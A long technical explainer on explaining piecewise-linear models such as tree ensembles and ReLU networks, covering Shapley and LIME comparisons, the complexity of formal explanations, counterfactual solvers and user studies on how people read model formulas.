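The tree above that starts with x₂ has a single leaf for all cases with negative x₂, where the output is always 2.03. The other tree's threshold for x₁ still divides that leaf in the grid. In that leaf, the marginal score for x₁ is −0.195 when x₁ is negative and +0.135 when it is positive. Moving x₁ across zero therefore reverses the sign of its score but leaves the prediction unchanged. The reversal is legitimate, since negative x₁ goes with lower outputs across the population. However, someone who takes the score as advice about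 a case in this leaf would wrongly expect the prediction to change when x₁ crosses zero.

ReLU networks behave less simply because their borders slant. Filom and colleagues use the function max(0, x₁ − x₂), with both features between 0 and 1, to show that marginal Shapley values need not be piecewise linear even though the network is. If the features are independent and evenly distributed, the score of x₁ is

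¼[x₁² − (1 − x₂)²] + ½ max(0, x₁ − x₂) − 1/12.

Wherever x₁ is below x₂, the network's output is a constant 0, but this score still follows a curve. At x₂ = 0.6, it rises from −0.113 to −0.083 as x₁ goes from 0.2 to 0.4. The formula for the score is more complicated than the formula for the network. Model trees don't have this curvature because their pieces are boxes, and piecewise-linear models with box-shaped pieces have marginal scores that are also piecewise linear on the grid.

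### LIME, SHAP and BreakDown against the exact formula

A computer can extract a network's exact local linear model, so using that formula seems a natural way to test other methods. Monke and colleagues, whose RENTT algorithm converts a network into a tree, ran such a test on two artificial functions and six public datasets. They define a feature's contribution as its weight in the local linear model times its value, and treat the result as the ground truth. Besides LIME and SHAP, they tested BreakDown, which fixes the features one after another at their actual values and records how the average prediction changes at each step.

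Each network had two hidden layers, with eight and four units, and the researchers scaled all the features to between 0 and 1. The table gives the average difference from the exact formula's scores, relative to the typical size of the two methods' scores. The first four rows are tasks with a numerical outcome, and the others are classification tasks.

| Task | LIME | SHAP | BreakDown |
|---|---|---|---|
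| Absolute value of x | 153% | 199% | 199% |
| 4x₁ + x₂ + 0.001x₃ | 293% | 383% | 383% |
| Diabetes progression | 332% | 478% | 474% |
| California house prices | 384% | 549% | 384% |
| Iris species | 2,921% | 2,548% | 1,800% |
| Diabetes diagnosis | 1,696% | 2,391% | 2,323% |
| Wine class | 4,532% | 3,926% | 2,696% |
| Car rating | 8,259% | 10,379% | 8,099% |

Monke and colleagues conclude that the established methods fail to reproduce known explanations. But the percentages need careful reading, as the second row shows. A purely linear function has no borders to cross, and SHAP recovers its slopes correctly. SHAP multiplies each slope by the feature's distance from its average, whereas the exact formula multiplies it by the feature's value, so the two contributions differ by a constant for each feature. The intercepts, the starting values to which the scores are added, also differ, and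 Monke and colleagues deliberately include them in the comparison. They report that this offset dominates the error on both artificial functions. An error of 383% can therefore arise even when both methods describe the same linear function correctly.

The much larger figures for classification probably also reflect a difference in units. RENTT converts scores into probabilities in a last step, separate from the tree. Its average contributions for the car ratings are as large as 6.43, which suggests that they apply to the scores before that step. If LIME, SHAP and BreakDown explained probabilities between 0 and 1, a gap of thousands of percent would be unsurprising.

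Differences in ranking are more informative because they don't depend on units. Monke and colleagues also averaged the contributions over each dataset and compared them with two Shapley-based measures for whole models. Shapley effects measure how sensitive the output is to each feature, and SAGE measures how much each feature adds to predictive accuracy. The rankings agreed well on five of the datasets, including the linear function, but hardly at all on the house prices and car ratings.

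For house prices, the exact formula ranked longitude first, with an average contribution of 0.66 in size, while both Shapley-based measures put its importance close to zero and ranked income first. These answers can both be right, because a contribution of weight times value depends on where the scale starts. In the scaled data, zero longitude is the western edge of the map. If longitude were measured from the eastern edge instead, its contribution for a house near that edge would drop from large to almost none, although the network could make exactly the same predictions. The weights of the local linear model are facts about the network, but treating weight times value as the true importance is a choice. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that importance can mean several things and that a comparison may favour the meaning one prefers.

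The exact formula is much faster than LIME and SHAP. In the paper's tests, its scores took 0.02 to 0.04 seconds to compute, compared with 13 to 28 seconds for LIME and 74 to 198 seconds for SHAP.

### Can identical models get different scores?

Monke and colleagues also applied each method to a network and to the equivalent tree. Since the two models give the same predictions, a good method should give them the same scores, a requirement known as implementation invariance. The scores often differed:

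| Task | LIME | SHAP | BreakDown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of x | 2% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 4x₁ + x₂ + 0.001x₃ | 20% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Diabetes progression | 12% | 22% | under 0.001% |
| California house prices | 38% | 52% | 4% |
| Diabetes diagnosis, two classes | 14% | 26% | under 0.001% |
| Iris species, three classes | 248% | 270% | 226% |
| Wine class, three classes | 150% | 249% | 225% |
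| Car rating, four classes | 277% | 274% | 278% |

Monke and colleagues take this as evidence that the methods depend on a model's implementation. They suggest that the methods may be sensitive to the abrupt boundaries between classes, or that small average scores inflate the percentages. Neither suggestion can explain a difference between identical functions. All three methods send inputs to the model and use only its outputs, so if two models return the same output for every input, only random sampling can make their scores differ.

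Random sampling probably explains some of the smaller differences for LIME and SHAP. Another possible cause is that the tree differed from the network on some of the inputs the methods used. RENTT keeps only the branches that occur in the data, but SHAP and BreakDown mix feature values from different cases, and LIME generates new ones. Some of these inputs may have needed branches that the tree lacked.

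BreakDown's scores for the network and the tree were practically the same on both diabetes tasks, but differed by more than 220% on all three tasks with more than two classes. This suggests a further cause, that the two models reported their outputs differently when there were several classes, for instance as probabilities in one case and raw scores in the other. The published results aren't enough to separate the possible causes, but rerunning each method on the same network with new random samples, and checking that both models agree on every input the methods generate, would do so. Path-dependent TreeSHAP, by contrast, uses the tree's structure, so its scores can depend on the implementation even without sampling.

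### Equal scores, opposite behaviour

Attribution scores have no agreed ground truth, so many researchers judge attribution methods by axioms, which are general conditions the scores should meet. Three common axioms are completeness (the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline), sensitivity (a feature that never affects the output gets a score of zero) and linearity (the scores for a sum of models are the sums of the individual models' scores). Integrated gradients and Shapley values with a fixed baseline meet all three for a ReLU network.

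*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) proves that for smooth models, any method that meets these conditions gives each feature its slope times its distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If small changes in the model can't greatly alter the scores, the remainder is at most LdM/2, where d is the number of features, M is the model's greatest curvature and L measures how much the scores can change when the model changes. The paper extends the argument to ReLU networks by slightly smoothing the borders between pieces.

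However, curvature increases as a border gets sharper, so the limit is of little use for a network with borders between the baseline and the input. For the single unit at (1, 1), slope times distance gives (2, 1), integrated gradients give (2/3, 1/3), and Shapley values are (1/2, 1/2).

The axioms also constrain a model's local behaviour very little. Bilodeau and colleagues proved an impossibility theorem about this. Taimeskhanov and Garreau summarise it as showing that, under very general assumptions, a large positive score from the classical methods doesn't justify concluding that a feature is important for the prediction.

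A feature can get the same score in two models that respond in opposite ways to a small change in it. Suppose one model is the straight line f(x) = x and the other is g(x) = 2 × max(0, x) − 4 × max(0, x − 0.75), which climbs to 1.5 at x = 0.75 and then falls to 1 at x = 1. Both models output 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so with a baseline of 0, any method that satisfies completeness must give the feature a score of 1 in both. Yet a small increase from x = 1 raises f and lowers g, so an applicant who increased x because of the positive score would do worse under g. The gradients at x = 1 are 1 for f and −2 for g, which distinguishes the models but doesn't show that g is higher at x = 1 than at the baseline.

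For a piecewise-linear model, an analyst can check whether this problem could arise. If the baseline and the input lie in the same convex piece, integrated gradients agree with the local linear model, and dividing each score by the feature's difference from its baseline value gives the slope. Shapley values agree too if all the mixed inputs stay in that piece. The theorem matters when the comparison involves more than one piece, as it usually does for a network with many pieces.

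Taimeskhanov and Garreau respond by giving up completeness and sensitivity and keeping only linearity. They define scores for very simple models, whose output is 1 inside a box and 0 elsewhere, and add these scores up to get scores for more complicated models. Different definitions for the simple models lead to different existing methods. In one version for two features between 0 and 1, each feature's score is the average output when that feature keeps its value and the other varies evenly over its range.

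For the single unit, this version gives (0.5, 0.25) at (1, 1) and (0.02, 0.09) at (0.6, 0.6). Both features get positive scores at the second point even though the unit is off, because some values of the other feature would switch it on. Taimeskhanov and Garreau also derive closed-form attributions for deep ReLU networks, so a computer can evaluate a formula instead of estimating an average by sampling. The averages in the two-feature version count all inputs equally, including combinations that never occur, so they describe the function rather than the people it scores.

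### Hiding bias where there are no data

Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model's owner can exploit these unrealistic inputs to hide bias from LIME and SHAP. The owner combines a discriminatory rule with a harmless one and a detector for artificial inputs. The model applies the discriminatory rule to real applicants but mostly applies the harmless one to the altered copies that LIME and SHAP create, so the explanations attribute its decisions to the features in the harmless rule. A piecewise model gives the owner many ways to do this, since the owner can choose the formulas in the empty pieces without changing any real applicant's decision.

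Restricting the queries to realistic inputs removes the detector's advantage. Conditional Shapley values do this in principle, but they are hard to estimate and can give credit to features that the model ignores. An auditor who has the network's weights can instead read the local linear models for real applicants. If the discriminatory rule uses a person's sex directly, the local linear model for that person will normally include a weight on sex.

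Local formulas can also mislead an auditor if the model's owner manipulates them. Taimeskhanov and Garreau mention earlier work in which researchers fine-tuned a network to make pictures of its feature scores unreliable. Suppose the owner adds a triangle wave to a model along one feature, with a height of 0.001 and sides 0.0001 wide. No output changes by more than 0.001, but the slope on that feature goes up or down by 10, depending on which side of a triangle the applicant is on. The local linear model is still exact, but only in a piece too narrow to be useful. Integrated gradients or a LIME fit over a wide neighbourhood would hardly change, because the wave's rises and falls cancel out. An auditor can therefore detect this manipulation by comparing the local slopes with the effect of a realistic change, such as a thousand euros of income.

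## Can explanations with guarantees be computed?

Two feature scores can disagree without either being wrong, but some other explanations make a claim that is either true or false, such as "this applicant's job and savings alone guarantee approval". No known method always finds or checks such explanations quickly for large ensembles and networks, and most researchers believe that none exists. Solvers still find them within seconds for many models of moderate size, although some are too long to be very useful.

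### Reasons, changes and exact scores

Suppose three small trees vote on a loan, and the lender approves anyone with at least two votes:

- Tree 1 votes for applicants with a steady job.
- Tree 2 votes for applicants with savings.
- Tree 3 votes for applicants with no missed payments and no other loan.

An applicant who meets all four conditions gets three votes. A sufficient reason is a set of feature values that fixes the prediction whatever values the other features take. The job and the savings form one, because they guarantee two votes. The job, the clean payment record and the absence of another loan form another. Dropping any of these three features breaks the guarantee, so this reason is minimal, but not the smallest.

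A contrastive explanation is a set of features that someone could change to flip the decision. Any single change removes at most one of this applicant's votes, so the smallest set has two features, for example the job and the savings. A missed payment together with another loan would not flip the decision, because both affect only tree 3. Every sufficient reason must share a feature with every contrastive explanation, because otherwise someone could flip the decision without changing any feature in the reason.

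A counterfactual explanation also gives the new values. For example, if a refused applicant has savings and no missed payments, but no job and another loan, repaying that loan would win the second vote.

The third explanation is the exact Shapley value, computed from the formula in the previous section without sampling error.

### What "hard" means

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. A problem is in P if that number grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, such as its square. NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. For the question "Can two changes flip this decision?", the proof is the changed input. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast method for one would give fast methods for them all.

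In coNP-complete problems, "no" answers have proofs that can be checked quickly. One counterexample shows that a set is not a sufficient reason, but confirming that the set is a sufficient reason means ruling out every counterexample. #P-hard problems are at least as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem.

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) uses these classes to compare single models with ensembles. Its table, which includes some earlier results, covers models that take yes/no features and output a decision. The results for Shapley values assume independent features.

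| Task | One tree | One linear model | Ensemble of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Compute exact Shapley values | P | #P-complete | #P-hard |

Σ₂ᵖ is a class of problems that researchers believe to be harder than NP. Solving one means deciding whether some choice works in every case, such as whether some set of five features guarantees approval for all values of the others.

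A computer can check a sufficient reason in one tree by deleting the branches that contradict the fixed values and testing whether the remaining leaves agree. In a linear model, it can give each free feature its least favourable value and calculate one score. These shortcuts fail in an ensemble because the trees share features. One tree may vote against an applicant only when income is high and another only when it is low, so the two trees can't both vote against the same applicant. A single ReLU network is as hard to explain as an ensemble of networks, because several networks can be merged into one.

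Exact Shapley values are hard to compute because we can use them to count the inputs a model approves. In the three-tree example, the ensemble approves six of the 16 possible applicants, so its average output is 6/16, or 0.375. For the applicant who meets all four conditions, the Shapley values are about 0.198 each for the job and the savings and 0.115 each for the other two features. They must add up to the applicant's output minus the average, 1 − 0.375 = 0.625, so we can calculate the number of approved inputs from their sum as 16 × (1 − 0.625) = 6. A fast method for computing exact Shapley values would therefore give us a fast way to count the approved inputs of any ensemble, and this counting problem is #P-hard.

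### A score is easier to explain than a decision

TreeSHAP is nevertheless fast for large ensembles because it explains the ensemble's score, which is a sum over trees. The final decision comes from comparing that score with a threshold or counting votes, so it is not a sum over trees.

Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, prove that marginal Shapley values of a summed score can be computed in polynomial time, even if the features depend on one another in certain ways that TreeSHAP does not cover. For a voted class label, the problem is NP-hard even with a single baseline. A bank can therefore efficiently compute exact marginal Shapley values for a credit score but not, in general, for the approval decision. Conditional Shapley values are NP-hard to compute for a single tree when the population is an ordinary dataset.

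*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) shows that parallel processing can greatly shorten the calculation of Shapley values for trees and summed ensembles. It also covers binarized networks, whose weights and unit outputs are all −1 or +1. Computing their exact Shapley values takes polynomial time if layer width has a fixed limit, but remains hard if only depth is limited. The polynomial-time guarantee does not extend to ordinary ReLU networks.

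### Why three trees are easier than two linear models

According to Bassan and colleagues, using only a few trees in an ensemble removes the difficulty, but making the trees small does not. Three trees with 64 leaves each have 64³ = 262,144 combinations of leaves, and a computer can check, for each one, whether the conditions contradict one another and how the trees vote. In the lender's example, it tests whether the job alone is a sufficient reason by looking for compatible leaves that vote against the applicant. "No savings" in tree 2 and "missed payment" in tree 3 are such leaves, so the job alone is not sufficient.

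With 100 such trees, there are about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ combinations. Under standard assumptions, the exponent in any method's running time must grow with the number of trees. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for one tree, but with a few trees a computer can quickly find a sufficient reason that can't be shortened.

Two linear models are enough to make all of these tasks hard, except finding the smallest sufficient reason, for which five are enough. The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is to determine whether some selection from a list of numbers adds up to a target. For example, suppose the numbers are 3, 5, 8 and 14, the target is 15, and each yes/no feature determines whether one number is included in the total. One model votes "yes" if the total is below 15, and the other if it is above 15. A tie counts as "yes", so the ensemble outputs "yes" unless the total is exactly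 15. No selection adds up to 15, so the output is always "yes" and even the empty set is a sufficient reason. If the target is 16 instead, the selection 3 + 5 + 8 makes both models vote "no".

A computer can compare leaves feature by feature because each leaf tests a few features separately, but a linear model combines all its features in one sum, so there is no short list of cases to check. The construction is somewhat artificial, though, because subset-sum is hard only for long lists of numbers with many digits. If the features could take any value between 0 and 1, a computer could answer the question quickly using linear programming.

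Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are better than many shallow ones when explanations matter. The 100 single-split trees described earlier are an exception, because a computer can check a sufficient reason by taking the lowest level of each free feature's step curve.

### Turning a network into on/off variables

A solver can often find an explanation without trying every combination. It treats the model as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Researchers also encode models this way to check safety properties.

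For a ReLU unit with weighted sum z and output a, *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) gives a standard version with an on/off variable δ. Together with the condition that a is never negative, the constraints are

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ z − (1 − δ)L, a ≤ δU,

where L and U are lower and upper limits on z. If δ is 1, the second and third constraints force a to equal z. If δ is 0, the first and last force a to be zero. In the lender's network from the first section, one unit is A = max(0, income − debt − 20). If both amounts lie between 0 and 100, L is −120 and U is 80.

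Suppose that network approves scores of at least 10, and an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 30 scores 1. Cutting the debt or raising the income by 20 thousand euros is enough for approval, because unit A switches on along the way and changes the formula. Under the local linear model, 5 + 0.2 × income − 0.4 × debt, the applicant would have to cut the debt by 22.5 thousand euros or raise the income by 45 thousand. To prove that no smaller total change works, the solver has to cover all four activation patterns.

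With 160 units there are up to 2¹⁶⁰ patterns. The solver first lets each δ take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem linear and easy to solve, and gives a lower bound on the size of the change. It then fixes some of the δs at 0 or 1 and discards groups of patterns whose lower bound is larger than the smallest change found so far.

The solver's speed depends strongly on how many units are always on or always off, and on the network's depth. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) points out that these units need no on/off variable. Depth makes the search harder because L and U can grow exponentially with the number of layers, as Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) explain in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*. When these limits are loose, the solver can rule out few possibilities.

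### The nearest box with a different decision

For a tree ensemble, the solver searches over boxes. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) gives each numerical feature a variable for the interval it falls in, bounded by the ensemble's thresholds. Each tree must select exactly one leaf, and the chosen intervals must satisfy that leaf's conditions. The solver loses nothing by ignoring exact values, because changing an income within its interval doesn't change any tree's output.

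The earlier pair of trees has income thresholds of 40 and 60 and debt thresholds of 30 and 50. An applicant with an income of 35 and a debt of 45 can reach one approved box by raising income to just above 40 and reducing debt to 30, a total change of 20. Reaching another approved box requires raising income to just above 60, a change of 25. The first option is the optimal counterfactual if a thousand euros of income and a thousand euros of debt are equally hard to change.

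Khouna and colleagues tested their method on ten datasets, using forests of 100 trees, each up to five questions deep. When the trees averaged their scores, the median time to find an optimal counterfactual ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds across the datasets, compared with 5.8 to 61.9 seconds for an earlier mixed-integer program. Both methods proved their answers optimal within the 15-minute limit in more than 99% of cases, so these particular problems are evidently not hard, even though the general problem is NP-complete.

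Preprocessing a forest can make each counterfactual much faster to compute. *Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2026) first converts the forest into an equivalent set of boxes, using the born-again tree method described earlier, and stores the boxes in a search index. The counterfactual is then the point nearest to the input that lies in a box with the desired decision. The table compares the times, in seconds, for this method and the mixed-integer program on forests of the same size.

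| Dataset | Mixed-integer program, 1,000 counterfactuals | Map, preparation | Map, 1,000 counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1,143 | 557 | 45.2 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 619 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| FICO (credit) | 1,273 | 0.9 | 17.6 |
| Pima (diabetes) | 42,983 | 467 | 32.1 |
| Seeds | 5,069 | 120 | 8.5 |

For 1,000 trees up to ten questions deep, preparing the map for the breast cancer data took almost two hours, but each answer then took 34 milliseconds. A variant that stops after a million boxes took three minutes to prepare and still proved that every answer in the test was optimal.

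Methods without guarantees can mislead people. In the same experiments, DiCE, a widely used sampling method, suggested changes that were on average 4.8 times as large as necessary on the seeds data. Another method, Feature Tweaking, found no valid counterfactual in 41% to 93% of cases, although one always existed.

Even a counterfactual that is provably the smallest change can be poor advice, because the input it suggests may be implausible. Khouna and colleagues used a separate model to flag unusual inputs and found that only 18% of the optimal counterfactuals on the seeds data were plausible, compared with 96% on a census dataset. When they required plausibility, all the counterfactuals passed this check, but median computation times rose to between 9 and 43 seconds.

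Changes can also affect one another. Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues (2020), in *Ordered Counterfactual Explanation by Mixed-Integer Linear Optimization*, use an artificial loan dataset in which one more unit of daily work raises income by 4 points and lowers health by 0.5. An applicant needs 4 more points of income, one more unit of work and 3 more points of health. The extra work produces all the extra income. Their method counts 3 points of effort for health if the applicant improves it first, and 3.5 if the applicant starts with the extra work. It therefore chooses the order as well as the changes. Its answers are reliable only if the assumed causal effects are accurate, and someone has to estimate those effects from data or expert knowledge.

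### Sufficient reasons can be long

A solver finds a minimal sufficient reason by starting with all the features and trying to drop them one at a time, as *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes. A feature stays if dropping it could change the prediction. With 30 features, this takes 30 solver calls. In many network studies, the dropped features may vary only within a set distance of their original values, so the guarantee covers only that range.

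*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reports that all 3,755 explanations of trained ReLU networks were completed. Finding a sufficient reason took 0.24 seconds on average, and finding a contrastive explanation took 0.06 seconds. However, the sufficient reasons contained 19.7 features on average, with a median of 15. A loan officer who reads that 15 values together guarantee a refusal has a correct explanation, but can't easily tell which value matters most or what to question.

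Explanations with guarantees are still difficult to compute for larger networks. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) presents an algorithm that is up to ten times as fast as earlier ones on small networks. For networks with hundreds of thousands of units, it uses a weaker definition of an explanation, which allows for questions the solver can't settle. These networks were trained to be easier to verify. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) states that existing verification tools do not scale to state-of-the-art networks.

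The difficulty also depends on the form of the network. For a sum of small networks that each take one feature, the number of questions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, according to *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026). If each small network can combine even a few features, finding the smallest sufficient reason is Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

A reason can be shorter if it only has to fix the prediction most of the time. In the three-tree example, if "yes" and "no" are equally likely for every feature, an applicant with a job is approved 62.5% of the time, so having a job is a sufficient reason at a threshold of 60%. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) treats these reasons and those that always fix the prediction in a single framework.

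The weaker requirement can make the computation harder. Suppose an approved applicant has a job, savings and a missed payment. If the reason includes only the job, the probability of approval is 62.5%. Adding the missed payment lowers it to 50%. Because adding a feature can lower the probability, a method that drops features one at a time may stop at a reason that is longer than necessary. Finding a minimal reason of this kind for a single decision is NP-hard, even for one tree.

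Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that the problem disappears when the probability is averaged over the whole population. Adding a feature then never lowers the average, so dropping features one at a time works. For any model that makes predictions quickly, including networks and tree ensembles, the method takes polynomial time on a fixed dataset. A bank could use the result to learn which features usually settle its decisions, but not to explain a refusal to a particular applicant, because those features may not settle that applicant's case.

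### Cheap to compute, hard to read

The complexity classes describe how work grows as models get larger, so they are a poor guide to whether a person can follow a particular model. A person can work through two linear models that use the same three yes/no features, since there are only eight inputs to try. Conversely, the formulas of the FICO network described earlier are quick to extract but hard to learn from.

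With counterfactual maps, a computer searches up to a million boxes in a few milliseconds and returns an answer that a loan applicant can understand and use, such as "repay €15,000 of the debt and earn €5,000 more". But an auditor who wants to know whether the lender treats similar applicants alike would also need to learn something from the boxes themselves, and there are too many for a person to read.

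## Can people predict and correct these models when they are shown how they work?

Experiments suggest that most people can follow a small decision tree, fewer can follow a logistic regression, and many cannot follow even a network with a handful of units. Being able to follow a model has not made people better at noticing its mistakes, and in several experiments people who saw the model's formula noticed fewer. Most of this evidence comes from models much smaller than those banks and hospitals use.

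### Working out an output by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested simulatability directly. They recruited 1,000 people with at least a high-school education through an online platform and paid each $3.50. Every participant worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small ReLU network, in random order. A logistic regression computes a score with a single linear formula, then converts it into a probability with an S-shaped curve.

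Participants saw the tree as a flow chart. For the other two models, they filled in a worksheet, multiplying each input by its weight, adding up the results and, in the network, replacing negative totals with zero. All the models gave yes-or-no answers about artificial data with two to five unnamed features, so knowledge of a subject couldn't help. The network had at most six hidden units. A footnote in the paper describes one hidden layer of three units, but the worksheet reproduced there has two such layers.

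Participants then had to say what the model would output if one feature changed slightly. They could look at their earlier calculations but had no blanks for new ones. Slack and colleagues chose the questions so that someone who guessed, or who always repeated the first answer, would be right half the time. They analysed answers from the 930 people who passed a simple addition test and said they had made a full effort.

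| Model | Correct output | Correct after a small change | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| ReLU network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |
| Expected from guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

These percentages include lucky guesses. If everyone who couldn't work out an answer guessed at random, about 54% of participants worked out the tree's output, 27% the logistic regression's and 20% the network's. After the small change, the figures are 55%, 25% and 7%. The network's 7% may be zero, because Slack and colleagues could not distinguish its 499 correct answers from guessing. The gap between the logistic regression and the network on the first task could be due to chance, but the tree's lead over both was clear on both tasks.

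The worksheets may have made the two formula-based models look harder than they are. In the last step, participants had to calculate 1/(1 + 2.7^(−total)) and check whether the result was above 0.5, even though checking whether the total was positive would have given the same answer. Slack and colleagues also suspect that some participants did not understand the tasks for these two models.

Size mattered as well as the type of model. Accuracy fell as the number of steps in a tree increased, and some people took more than 30 minutes to calculate a network's output. The researchers dropped a planned dataset with ten features because even the pilot versions took too long. In their example tree, reaching an answer takes five questions for one input and ten for another. An ensemble of hundreds of trees can require thousands of questions, so we can't assume these results carry over to ensembles.

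### Could people learn to use the pieces?

The sample worksheet in the paper shows that the second task can be much easier than the first. Its inputs are a = −85 and b = −17. The three units in the second layer have weighted sums of about −0.8, −221 and −85, so all three are off. The network's score is therefore the constant −4.78, and the answer is "no".

The follow-up question lowers a to −89. The answer can change only if one of the three units switches on. The first unit's weights round to zero, so its sum hardly depends on the inputs. The sums of the other two, already below zero, fall by about 11 and 4. The answer is still "no", and a person who knows that a unit contributes nothing while it is off can see this without redoing the calculation.

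A local linear model and its borders are supposed to support this kind of reasoning. The worksheet took participants through the arithmetic but did not point out the shortcut. The poor result after a small change therefore shows that people don't discover such reasoning by themselves while filling in a form, but it leaves open whether an hour of training would be enough to teach it.

### Experts misread weights too

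People with expertise in machine learning also have this difficulty. In *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024), Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues surveyed AI researchers and practitioners at their own firm, JPMorgan. They invited 101 people, 46 responded, and the analysis covers the 36 who completed the practice questions and answered enough of the rest. Each of the six test questions gave the weights of a two-feature logistic regression, along with an input and the model's output for that input. Participants had to say whether a change in one feature would raise or lower the output, and whether by about 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3.

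The size of the change is hard to judge because the weights apply before the S-shaped curve. Suppose a feature has a weight of 1.61, so raising it by one unit multiplies the odds of default by five. For a borrower with a 10% risk, the odds go from 1:9 to 5:9, and the risk rises by 26 percentage points to 36%. For a borrower with a 25% risk, the odds go from 1:3 to 5:3, and the risk rises by 37.5 points to 62.5%.

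Dervovic and colleagues propose replacing the curve with a piecewise-linear function that is flat at 0, slopes up, and is flat again at 1. Dividing a weight by about 5.2 then gives its effect on the probability, so the weight of 1.61 adds 31 percentage points for every borrower, unless the probability reaches 0 or 1.

Participants answered the same questions about the piecewise-linear version, without knowing that the two models were related. They got the direction of the change right more often than with the logistic regression, by 3 to 16 percentage points (95% confidence interval), and the size right more often by 23 to 50 points. With the logistic regression, the most common answer about size was "don't know". Thirteen people found the piecewise-linear version easiest to use, one preferred the logistic regression, and more than thirteen chose neither. Many participants therefore read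 the simpler model correctly without feeling confident about it.

The gap may overstate the difference in readability. Participants didn't know what kind of formula either model used and had to infer it from the practice questions, which is easier with a straight line than with a curve. Someone who knew the model was a logistic regression could have calculated the right answer. The sample was also small and made up of volunteers.

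With this remedy, the model ranks borrowers almost as accurately as before, but it rounds any risk below about 7% down to zero and any risk above about 93% up to 100%. For one family of additive models, this affected around 80% of the predictions on a large loan dataset. The problem the remedy addresses also arises in ReLU networks that output probabilities, since their local linear models describe only the score.

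### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

Both of these studies scored people on how well they could predict the model's output. Someone who oversees a model also has to notice when that output is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) measured the two abilities separately in four randomised experiments with a total of 3,800 lay people, and registered their hypotheses in advance.

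Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear model. For some, the model used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and for others it used eight. Half of each group saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and the other half saw a black box. The researchers chose models and apartments for which all versions gave the same rounded predictions in the main comparisons, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

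In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions best, with average errors about 0.9 standard deviations smaller than those of the other groups. This figure and the effect sizes below are calculated from the published test statistics. People who saw all eight weights did worst, worse even than those who saw no weights.

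Better guesses did not lead to better use of the model. On ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate if they had adopted the model's price. But people with the two-feature formula departed from that price about as much as people with the eight-feature black box did (p = 0.5). The formula group reported slightly more confidence in the model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but the difference was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment.

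Later apartments tested whether people would catch a large mistake by the model. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model overpriced it because it adds $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People stayed closer to the inflated price when they could see the weights, and the table shows by how much.

| Experiment | Participants | Main difference in design | Effect of seeing the weights |
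|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | 0.19 standard deviations closer |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | 0.34 closer |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimate before seeing the model | No significant effect |
| 4, no warning | 397 | No guess about the model's prediction | 0.37 and 0.35 closer (two apartments) |
| 4, with a warning | 403 | Message about the unusual apartment | No significant effect |

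An effect of 0.35 is moderate. If the estimates follow a bell curve, about 64% of the people who saw the weights stayed closer to the model's price than the typical person who didn't see them. That figure would be 50% if the weights had made no difference.

A less extreme apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, had a known sale price. People estimated its price more accurately without a model than with one, and those who saw the model's weights made larger errors than those given a black box. But on ordinary apartments, having a model greatly improved people's estimates.

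### Information overload and anchoring

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations. One is information overload, in which a screen full of weights distracts people from the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The other is anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have already seen or stated. In the first two experiments, participants gave their final estimate while looking at their own guess of the model's prediction. Those who understood the two-feature formula had guessed an inflated price, while those with a black box had often guessed lower because they assumed the model would allow for the strange layout.

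The fourth experiment removed the guess, and people who saw the weights still did worse, so anchoring on that guess can't be the whole explanation. When a red message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms, estimates improved and people who saw the weights no longer did clearly worse. This fits information overload, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers did not measure what people looked at or vary the amount of information on the screen.

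The third experiment suggests having people record their own estimate before they see the model, as a precaution. But that experiment also had a shorter training phase, and the researchers did not randomly assign people between it and the first experiment, so Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues present the precaution as something to test. They also suggest automatic warnings about unusual cases, and hiding a model's weights until someone asks for them.

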